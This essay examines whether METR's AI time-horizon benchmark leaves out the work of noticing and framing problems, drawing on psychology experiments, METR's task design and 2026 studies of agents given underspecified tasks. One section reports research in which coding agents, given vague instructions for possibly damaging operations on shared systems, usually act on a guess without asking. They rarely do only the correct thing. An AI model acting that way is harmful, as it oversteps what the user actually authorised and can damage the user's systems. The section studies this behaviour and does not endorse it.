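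Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about treating a tumour after they had read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not a small one, so he splits his army, sends each group down a different road, and has them arrive together. Other students read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. The researchers then told some of them that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem.

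| What the students had | Students | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Parade story, with a hint that it might help | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story, with the same hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, with a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |

The last two groups knew the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Students given the hint weren't told which story to use or how it resembled the medical problem, yet 11 of 12 succeeded, compared with three of 15 without the hint. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the connection unaided.

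These groups were tiny, and a further experiment found a smaller gap. When the fortress story was the only one to remember, 43% of students found the solution before the hint and 76% after it. Pedone (2001) summarised the 1980 experiments and a second series that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983. About 10% of people found the solution with no story, about 30% found it with a story, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint. On those figures, five of every eight people who could use the story had to be told it was relevant. Bauernschmidt's replication in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that people did significantly better with the hint. She compared noticing an analogy to remembering to do something you had planned, such as posting a letter when you pass the postbox.

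Already having the problem in mind did not help people notice that the story applied to it. Gick and Holyoak had one group work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading about the general, to imitate a scientist who comes across the missing idea by chance. Of these students, 35% found the solution straight after the story, against 41% of those who read the story first. Even among the 22 people who had thought of splitting up the army themselves, only nine applied the idea to the tumour, although the instructions suggested that they try.

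All this concerns analogies between distant subjects. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that beginners in statistics or programming often use a worked example to solve a new problem, and that people are much less likely to do this without a hint when the two problems come from different fields and look different. A programmer who has seen a similar bug before may need no hint.

The fortress story also led students to make fewer other suggestions, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for students without a story. Only 2% of those who read it proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those without a story. A framing saves time partly because it stops people from looking elsewhere, which is harmful if the framing is wrong. The programmer at the garden-tool shop who has been given a note about postcodes is unlikely to check whether a competitor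 has cut its prices.

### Knowing that there is something to find

Someone told to fix a bug also learns that there is one, however well or badly the instruction describes it. Research on visual search suggests how much this knowledge may help.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The usual explanation, summarised by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner on pictures that seem empty.

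Some of these misses in the laboratory are just hasty key presses, and people can catch many of their mistakes when they have a chance to correct their last answer. But the effect also occurs among professionals doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had radiologists read mammograms in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and in a test set where it was common. According to the trade site HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test set. Only their expectations differed between the two settings, since the images and the skill needed to read them were the same.

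The gap can be wider still when the target is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person monitoring a computer system is in a similar position, since there is no fault on most days and any particular fault may occur once in several years.

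Cox notes that when targets are rare, people make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. Someone who expects a target will therefore also report more things that aren't there, so expectation does not simply make people more perceptive. Even in the easiest condition, these experiments did not tell people outright that a target was present, whereas the solver of a benchmark task can be nearly certain that there is something to do and that it is possible.

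Chess should provide a cleaner test, because the same position can appear in a puzzle, where the player knows that a strong move exists, or in a game, where nobody says so and most positions don't have one. Chess.com's *Can You Spot The Tactics That Puzzle World Champion Ray Robson Missed?* describes how Robson, a grandmaster, solved more than 50 puzzles in under three minutes, less than four seconds each, and then shows winning tactics that he overlooked in his own games. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that players train their intuition for recognising the critical positions that deserve a long think. In a puzzle, the player doesn't have to recognise that the position is critical.

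The Robson example is only an anecdote. Someone picked out the tactics he missed and left out the many he must have found, and a player in a game also has to think about an opponent, a clock and earlier moves. A fair comparison would give matched players the same positions and tell only half of them that a winning move exists. Without that comparison, the chess example illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

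### What a human baseline measures

These experiments imply that the time a person needs for a task depends on how the task is framed as well as on the task itself. A professional whom METR hires to fix a faulty input file knows that there is a fault, which files to look in, and that the job is small enough for somebody to have turned it into a test. A scientist whose simulation gives slightly odd results knows none of this, and may spend a day suspecting the theory. METR could accurately record nine minutes for the same work that took the scientist a day.

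The usual size of the gap is unknown. The factors of two to 16 come from rewording puzzles that were fully specified in every version. Even a 16-fold gap would be only four doublings of the time horizon, but there is no good reason to apply a ratio from puzzles about monsters and globes to software. Most of the people in these studies were students with no special knowledge of the problem, and puzzles of this type take between about five minutes and two hours. Physicists sorted problems by their underlying principles, which suggests that experts probably depend less on wording in their own field. The main evidence that professionals are affected too comes from the mammograms, and it concerns rarity rather than wording.

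A short baseline can understate an AI system's ability, as it would if an agent could find the fault in the scientist example from odd results alone but was credited with only a nine-minute task. The memory limits that slow people on the monster puzzles may not slow a machine by the same factor.

A longer baseline would not fully capture how hard something is to notice. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts, but the hint in the tumour experiments changed how many people succeeded, and Gick and Holyoak's main results don't show whether those who succeeded were slow. Someone who thinks of the story of the general may solve the problem in a minute. In visual search, people who rarely find a target also stop looking sooner, so missing something can take less time than finding it. If METR timed people on unframed work and kept only the successes, it could record a short time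 for a task that nearly everyone failed.

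## How much of the finding has been done before the clock starts?

By the time a person or an AI agent sees a METR task, its designers have settled much of what an employee would have to find out.

### One eight-hour task

The suite's eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering come from a METR benchmark called RE-Bench. In one of them, the solver receives a damaged language model and has to restore as much of its performance as possible. The designers shuffled the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, so the model looks up the wrong list for each word. The METR researcher David Rein explained in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that solvers can work out the shuffling by analysing the data or training the model further.

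Kwa and colleagues give the task's description and scoring rule. The last column below describes a hypothetical engineer whose model at work has simply started to give poor results.

| Question | What the task supplies | What the engineer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Yes, the model is corrupted | Notice that the results are worse than they should be |
| What is wrong? | Somebody shuffled the embeddings | Rule out the training data, the code and the test itself |
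| Is it worth fixing? | Yes, or there would be no task | Weigh a repair against using another model |
| What is there to work with? | The damaged model and a computer with the necessary tools | Track down the files and get access to them |
| What counts as better? | Lower error on a named collection of web text | Decide which of the model's abilities matter |
| When should work stop? | After eight hours | Judge whether more effort would pay |
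| Can anyone do it? | Yes, other people have | Find out by trying |

The scoring rule even sets how much each improvement counts. The score is the logarithm of the amount by which the model's error exceeds 1.5, so cutting the error from 3.5 to 2.5 counts as much as cutting it from 2.5 to 2.0. To succeed, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Task instructions usually run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Much of the framing is in the accompanying files and the scoring program. METR's *Specification*, a page from its guide for outside task writers, suggests what to prepare before building anything: the task's purpose, resources, prompt and scoring rubric, an estimate of how long a person would need, and an outline of the steps with the hard ones marked. The outline isn't part of the prompt, but it means somebody has usually thought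 through a route to the solution. METR also had at least one person complete every task to confirm that it was possible, and left these trial runs out of the human baselines when they didn't follow the normal procedure.

A small change to the instructions can make a task take people much longer. In one task, the solver looks up a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. METR made a second version that didn't mention the report and had meaningless file and folder names. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, although the question and answer were the same.

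### Why METR builds tasks this way

METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and says it made them self-contained for fairness. Employees draw on earlier conversations and years of working with the same code, which neither an AI agent nor a hired stranger has. Vague assignments also make times hard to compare, because two people who frame an assignment differently will do different work, and the average of their times won't describe either job.

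Automatic grading is a practical need. METR runs each agent six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs per model. When people graded a set of code changes by hand, the staff who maintained the code took 3.5 minutes per attempt and outside contractors took eight. At those rates, grading 1,000 runs would take 58 or 133 hours, even though the changes were small. The contractors also agreed with each other less, with correlations of 50–60% between their grades, against 88–91% for the maintainers. Grading open-ended work reliably by hand therefore takes up the time of the people who know it best.

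Human baselines are expensive too. Lee (2026) calculated in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. People also fail at the tasks. METR could use 286 of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks, and vaguer instructions would presumably waste more. Kwa describes a trade-off between realism, diversity and the costs of building and running a benchmark in his note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits.

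Even so, making the tasks costs the most. Rein put the cost of the HCAST baselines between tens of thousands of dollars and the low hundreds of thousands, and said that creating tasks was more expensive and more difficult. METR offered outside writers $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task they wrote, according to its *Introduction* to the same guide, but has since paused the offer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reports that the people METR timed earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At these rates, the writer of an eight-hour task would have received $2,400, and a person who took eight hours to solve it would have received between $400 and $2,000.

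These payments give a rough price for framing a problem, which is higher than the price for solving one. But the task writers also had to build the software environment and the scoring, which an employee framing a problem for a colleague can skip, and METR paid only for tasks it liked. The figures don't show how many hours the framing took.

### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 *messiness* factors, which are features of real work that benchmarks tend to lack. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The last column, which is not part of METR's list, sorts the factors by whether they concern finding or framing a problem.

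| Factor | Present when | Finding or framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit generalizability | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for the obvious purpose, and the grading checks for this | Yes |
| Non-explicit scoring | Solvers don't know exactly how they will be scored, and this affects what they should do | Yes |
| No verification provided | Solvers get no ready way to check their answer as they work | Yes |
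| Information seeking | Solvers must gather facts they couldn't have known beforehand | Yes |
| Real-life source | The task comes from or represents a real problem, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part | Partly |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the solver's own actions caused an effect | Partly |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all of the grading | Partly |
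| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | Partly |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as guesses | No |
| Not easily reset | Going back to the starting state is difficult | No |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional could well make an early error that permanently lowers the achievable score | No |
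| Dynamic environment | Things that matter change even if the solver does nothing | No |
| Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of poor play | No |
| Real-time coordination | The solver has to work with others, or manage several processes, as events unfold | No |
| Self-modification | The solver has to alter part of itself or build itself a tool | No |
| Self-improvement | The solver has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks | No |

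The first four concern framing because they leave the goal, the relevant information or the test of success partly open. Whether the next four do is debatable. METR's example of one of these, difficult counterfactuals, is a computer network that sometimes slows down for reasons the instructions don't mention. An agent asked to speed it up has to notice this second problem. The remaining eight describe conditions that make solving harder. In a chess match, for example, mistakes are hard to recover from and the opponent exploits them, but the player already knows the goal.

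None of the 16 factors covers choosing what to work on or noticing that anything needs doing, so a task could have all 16 and still be assigned by someone else.

The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Agents succeed less often on messier tasks, but every factor counts for one point, so we can't tell from the total whether this is because the problem hasn't been framed for them.

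These ratings cover the original suite. Newsroom America reports that in one task METR added in November 2026, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. The model has to define far more of the problem itself, though METR still chose the assignment.

### Insiders and strangers

To see how agents handled real work, METR took five issues (written requests for a change) from one of its own code repositories. For four tasks, it had times for both its own maintainers and outside contractors. The maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93. The contractors were about five to 18 times slower, and only two of their four solutions were good enough to accept unchanged.

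The 20-minute issue consisted of a title and one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Bootstrapping calculates error bars by drawing repeated samples from the data.) This fully defines the problem for a maintainer, who already knows which file to look at, why the weights matter and what a correct result would look like. The contractor had to work all of that out, and after 113 minutes had a solution that still needed changes.

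Kwa and colleagues call this kind of knowledge *context*, meaning information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts lack. Some of it is simple familiarity, such as knowing what certain tools are, which contractors had to ask about. Some of it is knowledge of the organisation's priorities, which lets a maintainer make framing decisions, such as choosing between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

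The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every issue, even though the ratios between their times varied a lot. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code. There were only four issues, but METR's check on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, fits the same pattern. Its tasks are real bug reports, with estimates of how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would take to fix them. METR's contractors spent 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes rated at under 15 minutes. On two rated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which is within the estimate. If the time needed to learn the context is fixed, it matters less as self-contained tasks get longer. But a month-long project has far more context to absorb, and Kwa and colleagues note that new software engineers often need weeks before they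 contribute much.

Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated, and that a task recorded at five hours might take a suitable engineer one hour. METR partly agrees, and says its estimates are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

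A baseline includes the time someone new to the code takes to understand another person's framing of the problem, but not the time it took to produce that framing. The maintainer's 20 minutes rest on months of earlier work with the code. Neither measurement includes the time somebody spent noticing that the error bars ignored the weights and deciding that this deserved an issue. A baseline can therefore overstate how long an insider would take to solve the problem and still leave out the time spent finding it.

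### Curators who look for unsolved problems

A benchmark's designers can choose the problems in advance even when nobody knows the answers. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set out to test AI systems on valuable unsolved problems and on past cases whose outcomes they conceal. Ten researchers with doctorates spent two months looking for suitable problems. They surveyed 561 industries, narrowed them to ten fields, collected 423 problems from the literature, workshops and practitioners, and picked 20 for the first release.

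Every candidate question needed a concrete objective, a defined output, a breakdown into intermediate tasks, a measurable scoring rubric, a source of data or feedback, at least one example that would run, and a way for outsiders to verify the result. It also needed an identifiable user, customer or beneficiary. The team rejected questions whose success ultimately depended on unstructured expert judgement, and questions that nobody would spend money to answer. Under these rules, the choosing and framing happen in advance, and problems that are hard to frame are excluded.

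Their first challenge without a known answer concerns Parkinson's disease. The solver receives data on which genes help diseased neurons survive, along with a public collection of compounds, and has to rank the compounds as possible treatments and explain how they might work. But the team has already chosen where to look (existing drugs), what evidence to use (this gene data), and how to score the ranking.

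If all ten researchers worked full time, the search took about 420 working days. That is one day for each problem on the long list, or 21 days for each one in the release, before anyone built its software. A company looking for its own next problem wouldn't need to survey 561 industries, and it could accept problems that are hard to score. Still, this is one of the few cases where we can even roughly estimate the work done before a benchmark's clock starts.

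### Finding time plus solving time

In a simple model, a whole job takes F + S, where F is the time a skilled person needs to notice, choose and frame a problem, and S is the time to solve it once it is framed. The time horizon measures only S. At the garden-tool shop, F was three working days, or 24 hours, and S was one hour, so a benchmark would count one of the 25 hours, or 4% of the total.

For an AI system, what matters is the chance of getting through both parts:

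P(whole job) = P(find) × P(solve)

METR doesn't measure P(find), so the 30% and 70% used here are invented. If an agent finds the right problem 30% of the time and works on problems at its 50% horizon, it completes 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of whole jobs. Perfect solving would raise this only to 30%, so better solving alone would never give the agent a 50% horizon for whole jobs. If it found the right problem 70% of the time, it would need to solve 71% of those problems to complete half of whole jobs. On the earlier success curve, with a slope of 0.6, it solves 71% of tasks that are about a third as long as its measured horizon.

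The multiplication is valid only if P(solve) refers to problems that the agent found for itself. The benchmark's 50% comes from problems that people chose and described. The agent may describe problems less well, which would lower its success. But the problems it can find may be largely the ones it can solve, since both depend on knowing the subject. If the agent can find 30% of the problems and solve 50%, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero, if the two sets don't overlap, to 30%, if it can solve everything it finds. The research on physicists and Soviet specialists suggests more overlap than chance would produce, and so a rate above 15%.

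The model also assumes that finding ends before solving begins. But the art students kept changing their problem after they had started to draw, and programmers often discover the real fault when a repair fails. Alternating between finding and solving can help. If the agent in the example can tell that it has solved the wrong problem, and gets one fresh attempt at finding the right one, its success rate rises from 15% to about 26%. But a long project may require several discoveries in a row. With four rounds of finding and solving, and an 80% chance of success at each step, only 17% of projects would succeed.

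There isn't always one right problem, either. A shop gains something by fixing its second most serious fault, but in the model that counts as a failure. Finding one problem can also lead to many fixes, as when an engineer spots a flaw in a template and 50 pages need the same correction. And F is a poor guide to P(find), since most people can get a ten-minute decision wrong.

### Can length measure difficulty at all?

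Adding F to S assumes that hours are a sensible unit for both. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The essay argues that there is no coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard as Shannon's, and questions how a "time horizon" could describe what made Isaac Newton unusual. Tasks can be difficult because they require physical effort, computation, persuasion, or a new scientific idea, and measuring them in hours doesn't make these kinds of difficulty comparable.

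Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a smaller version of the same worry. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a few minutes for people who can do them, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out, because models already answer questions that very few people can, yet still struggle with tasks that have many ordinary steps. Task length is meant to reflect something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though METR's attempts to count actions directly had not produced much.

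The essay's other argument bears more directly on problem finding. Its author calls a problem "benchmarkable" if it can be specified precisely and its answer checked automatically. Because the criteria for solving such a problem are already known, its solution tends to lie closer to existing knowledge. AI companies can also train on those criteria, so models should do unusually well on benchmarkable problems. The author allows for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics, which are very hard even though everyone knows what a solution would look like. Shannon's work wasn't benchmarkable, because he had to define the quantity his theorems were about, and nobody could have written a scoring rule for that beforehand.

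One commenter argues that the horizon is an observed regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Researchers also rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its prediction error, without fully understanding why they hold. The author partly agrees, since a measure can be useful even if it only correlates with what we care about. For example, scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, correlate with many abilities that look nothing like the test.

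The reply works for METR's narrower purpose. A horizon can track progress on a defined set of software tasks even if no number of hours describes Shannon. But the horizon then depends heavily on how the set is defined. In a further note, METR (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimates that the mix of tasks can shift a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. That range comes from resampling METR's existing tasks, all of which were framed by someone other than the solver, so it can't show how far the horizon would move on work that began without a framing. Rein himself thought people's ability to specify tasks clearly might turn out to be what limits the speed-up from AI.

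## Do AI agents do worse when the framing is taken away?

All of METR's tasks come with a framing, so the time horizon by itself can't show how much an agent depends on one. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task with a less detailed description, much as psychologists gave people the same puzzle in different words. Several groups ran this kind of test in 2025 and 2026, and agents usually succeeded less often, sometimes half as often. It is harder to tell how much of the drop happened because agents couldn't frame the problem themselves.

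### Deleting a line from the instructions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model mark the pieces of each description that they could delete. They sorted the pieces into four types: goals (what the agent should produce), constraints (rules or thresholds it has to respect), inputs (the files or systems it should work from) and context (background knowledge, such as which team "the team" refers to). The files, tools and grading stayed the same.

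One of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, tests whether agents can choose and use the right software tools. The table below shows the percentage of its tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts. In the last column, the agent could question a simulated user, a second language model that had the deleted text and answered only questions about it.

| Model | Full description | One piece deleted | Two pieces deleted | Two pieces deleted, agent can ask |
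|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The test's design guarantees part of the drop. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once with the full description, which is why those three score 100 with it. They then tried the thinned versions on agents and chose the final set so that half were versions on which every trial had failed. Agents reliably solved only a fifth of the set. A different mix would have given a different drop, so we can't infer from these figures how often a missing line matters in ordinary work.

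In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 84 of these thinned tasks and separated the results by the type of missing information. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and added DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas. The other benchmark shown here, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of changes to real software projects. The figures are again the percentages of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

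| Missing information | MCP-Atlas, full | MCP-Atlas, thinned | SWE-Bench Pro, full | SWE-Bench Pro, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80 | 40 | 83 | 46 |
| Input | 57 | 33 | 83 | 63 |
| Constraint | 12 | 12 | 81 | 56 |
| Context | 80 | 60 | 67 | 75 |

Removing the goal lowered scores the most on both MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 40 points. Removing a constraint didn't lower scores on MCP-Atlas, because agents failed nearly all of those tasks even with the full description. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro seemed to rise when context was removed, but this is probably noise because the context figures come from very few tasks. On the third benchmark, a set of office jobs in a simulated company, agents solved at most 29% of any group of tasks even with the full description, and the drops were small.

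A missing goal could halve an agent's success in at least three ways. The agent may be unable to work out a sensible goal from what is left. It may carry on when it should have asked for clarification. Or it may pick a reasonable goal and do the work well, but be marked wrong by a grader that checks for the original goal.

### Whether agents ask

Agents recovered much of their loss on MCP-Atlas when they could ask for the missing information. With two pieces of information deleted, each model recovered between half and just over two thirds of what it had lost. These agents could do the work once they had the information, and they could often tell that they needed it.

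Agents were worse at noticing that a detail was missing when a vague phrase stood in its place. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" could be harder for the agent than deleting it. They think an outright gap may prompt the agent to look for what is missing, whereas a vague phrase often leads it to make a confident but wrong assumption.

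Gulati and colleagues also ran a test in which agents didn't have to notice that information was missing. They switched off the agent's ability to ask and supplied the information at a set point in the run. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received the goal a tenth of the way through solved 78% of the tasks, almost as many as with the full description. These runs usually take six to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through is the first or second action. Agents that received the goal 30% of the way through solved only 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Apparently the agents had committed to the wrong job and didn't recover. A wrong start did less damage on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that received the goal 90% of the way through still solved 71%, compared with 46% for agents that never received it.

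Models differ widely in how often they ask questions without being told to. In 300 sessions on office tasks with details removed, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%. Both completion rates are so low, though, that the tasks were probably too hard for these models regardless of how they approached them.

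In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents act on vague instructions when a mistake could cause damage. They built 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of code or silencing an alert, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its object, and whether the action would affect a contained test system or a shared live one. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all wordings of a task.

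The most precise wordings named the object in full, while the vaguest used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. Across five combinations of model and agent software, agents acted in 71% of runs with the most precise wordings and 60% with the vaguest. When they acted, the share of runs in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68% to 9%, so success over all runs fell from about 48% to 5%. Vagueness about the action lowered success less, from 51% to 29% of the runs in which agents acted. Agents acted about as often whatever the possible damage, in 65.5% of runs when the system was contained and 64% when it was shared.

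*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites this study to support a broader claim that no current agentic system frames the problem it is solving, and that coding agents mostly assume a framing "without flagging it as a choice". DeepSeek-v4 fits that description fairly well, since it acted in 83% of its runs and asked in fewer than 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits it less well, since it acted in about half of its runs and asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the software around it.

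The study also didn't measure whether agents flagged their guesses. Ji and colleagues classified an agent's closing message only when the agent had not acted, so an agent that guessed and then told the user would count the same as one that guessed and didn't. Choosing among several old branches is also only a small part of framing, because the user has already decided that an old branch should be deleted.

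How often an agent asks the user questions may be fairly easy to change. The same OpenAI model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex software but in only 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. If so, part of what looks like poor judgement by the model is due to the software it runs in.

For many of these tasks, asking is the only right response. Even a person who is good at framing problems couldn't tell which item to delete if told to remove "the old one" from a list of five old ones. Guessing is a mistake, but it doesn't show that an agent would frame a problem badly if it had the facts.

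### When the grader has one answer in mind

A program that checks the result is usually written with a particular solution in mind, and a less detailed description leaves the agent more room to choose another. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each task a problem statement, a list of requirements that people wrote while consulting the tests, and, where necessary, an interface naming the functions that the tests will call. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved fewer problems when the researchers withheld the requirements and the interface. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions.

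Suppose the garden-tool shop wants a page that lists a customer's past orders. The programmer writes a function called "get_orders" and the page works, but the programmer fails if the tests look for a function called "list_orders". Nobody could work out that name from what the shop needs. In a similar experiment, *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark for building new software features, removed the function signatures, which give each function's name and inputs. It concluded that agents depend heavily on clearly defined interfaces. That is true of agents taking this kind of test, but a shop owner wouldn't care what the function was called.

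Task descriptions are also often faulty in benchmarks from which nobody has deliberately removed details. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It looked for unclear instructions, computer environments missing something the task needed, and grading that rejected good answers or relied on a wrong one. In one of their examples, the instruction is to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that the instruction doesn't mention.

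The auditing agent reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable as written, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 38.4% for professional work, where answers are harder to grade. People who checked 56 of these reports fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the reports, about 19% of the tasks would have a major fault.

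Leaving out the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line. Removing tasks that models tend to fail will raise an average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so people need to check the faults themselves. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major faults sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

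The designers of these benchmarks were trying to describe the tasks properly. Deleting text from a sound task can produce the kind of fault the audit looks for, so rigid grading could account for a larger share of the drop in the deletion experiments. For example, changing "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" creates a different task that an agent can complete perfectly and still fail. Pu and colleagues therefore threw out versions where every run reached the same valid alternative, which removed 18 of 233 candidates on the office benchmark. But this filter doesn't catch tasks where different runs pick different reasonable goals.

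Researchers could avoid the problem by grading the description instead of the finished work. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents have to find the deficiencies in a software specification and improve it. Somebody still has to decide what makes a specification better, and competent engineers may disagree.

### From a business problem to a mathematical one

The deletion experiments mostly take away facts that only the person giving the task could know. To test framing, researchers need to leave the facts in and let the agent work out what kind of problem they describe. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best plan within given limits. Agents read a description in the language of a production manager or a financial analyst, then have to state the mathematical problem, write a program that solves it, and report the result.

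In one task, a workshop cuts customers' orders from rolls of material. Each order must come from a single roll, fetching a roll from storage takes 30 minutes, and the workshop has room for only three rolls. Orders come in around the clock, and each must be ready within 50 or 70 minutes. The firm wants first to fill every order, then to avoid substitute materials, then to move rolls as little as possible, and last to save material.

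Words like "rolls", "cutting" and "waste" suggest the cutting stock problem, a textbook exercise in cutting rolls to minimize waste. In this task, waste is the lowest priority, and nobody knows what the next order will be. A good program lets some orders wait so that one roll can serve several. Fu and colleagues say that programs using the textbook approach often move rolls two to three times as much as necessary. The undergraduates who grouped physics problems by whether they included a slope made a similar mistake.

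Fu and colleagues ran five models and scored them out of 5, with 35% of the marks for the mathematical formulation, 40% for the code and 25% for the report. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 2.9, Qwen3-Max 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 1.9, while Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 were around 1 or below. The researchers treat 3 as an acceptable score for a task, and no model's average reached 3.

The scores for the separate parts are more informative. Sonnet 4 averaged only about 1.65 for the correctness of its formulation. All five models did better at writing code that matched their formulation than at getting the formulation right. They tended to choose the wrong problem and then implement it faithfully, as we would expect if framing was the weak point.

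But the main scores don't include a run in which the agents received the correct formulation, although the benchmark's design allows for one. Without it, we can't tell how many marks the agents lost because they had to find the formulation themselves. They might have scored poorly even with the correct formulation, because some of the mathematics is advanced. Fu and colleagues point to another benchmark, MIPLIB-NL, where specially trained models that scored 80 to 95% on textbook-style problems scored at most 5.5% on problems taken from industry. But the industrial problems are enormous as well as harder to recognise, so either difference could have lowered the scores. About 48% of the errors were in the formulation.

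The scoring is also strict about method. In another task, an agent divides a company's engineers into two product lines so that as many people who work together as possible end up on different lines, within staffing rules. With 12 engineers, there are only 2,048 ways to divide them, so a program can try them all. An agent that does this finds the best answer but gets at most 2 out of 5 for its formulation, because the graders want a particular approximation technique. Marking the agent down is reasonable, since the instructions ask for a program that also handles companies of other sizes. But a low formulation score can be partly due to the agent framing the problem differently from the graders.

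### Messier tasks in METR's suite

People also take longer on vague tasks, and we should allow for that before concluding that agents have a special weakness. The vaguer version of METR's file-search task took people 53 minutes instead of 24. On the success curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time at 24 minutes would succeed about a third of the time at 53. A drop of that size would mean only that the task had become harder for everyone. The deletion experiments measured only agents, so we can't correct their results for this.

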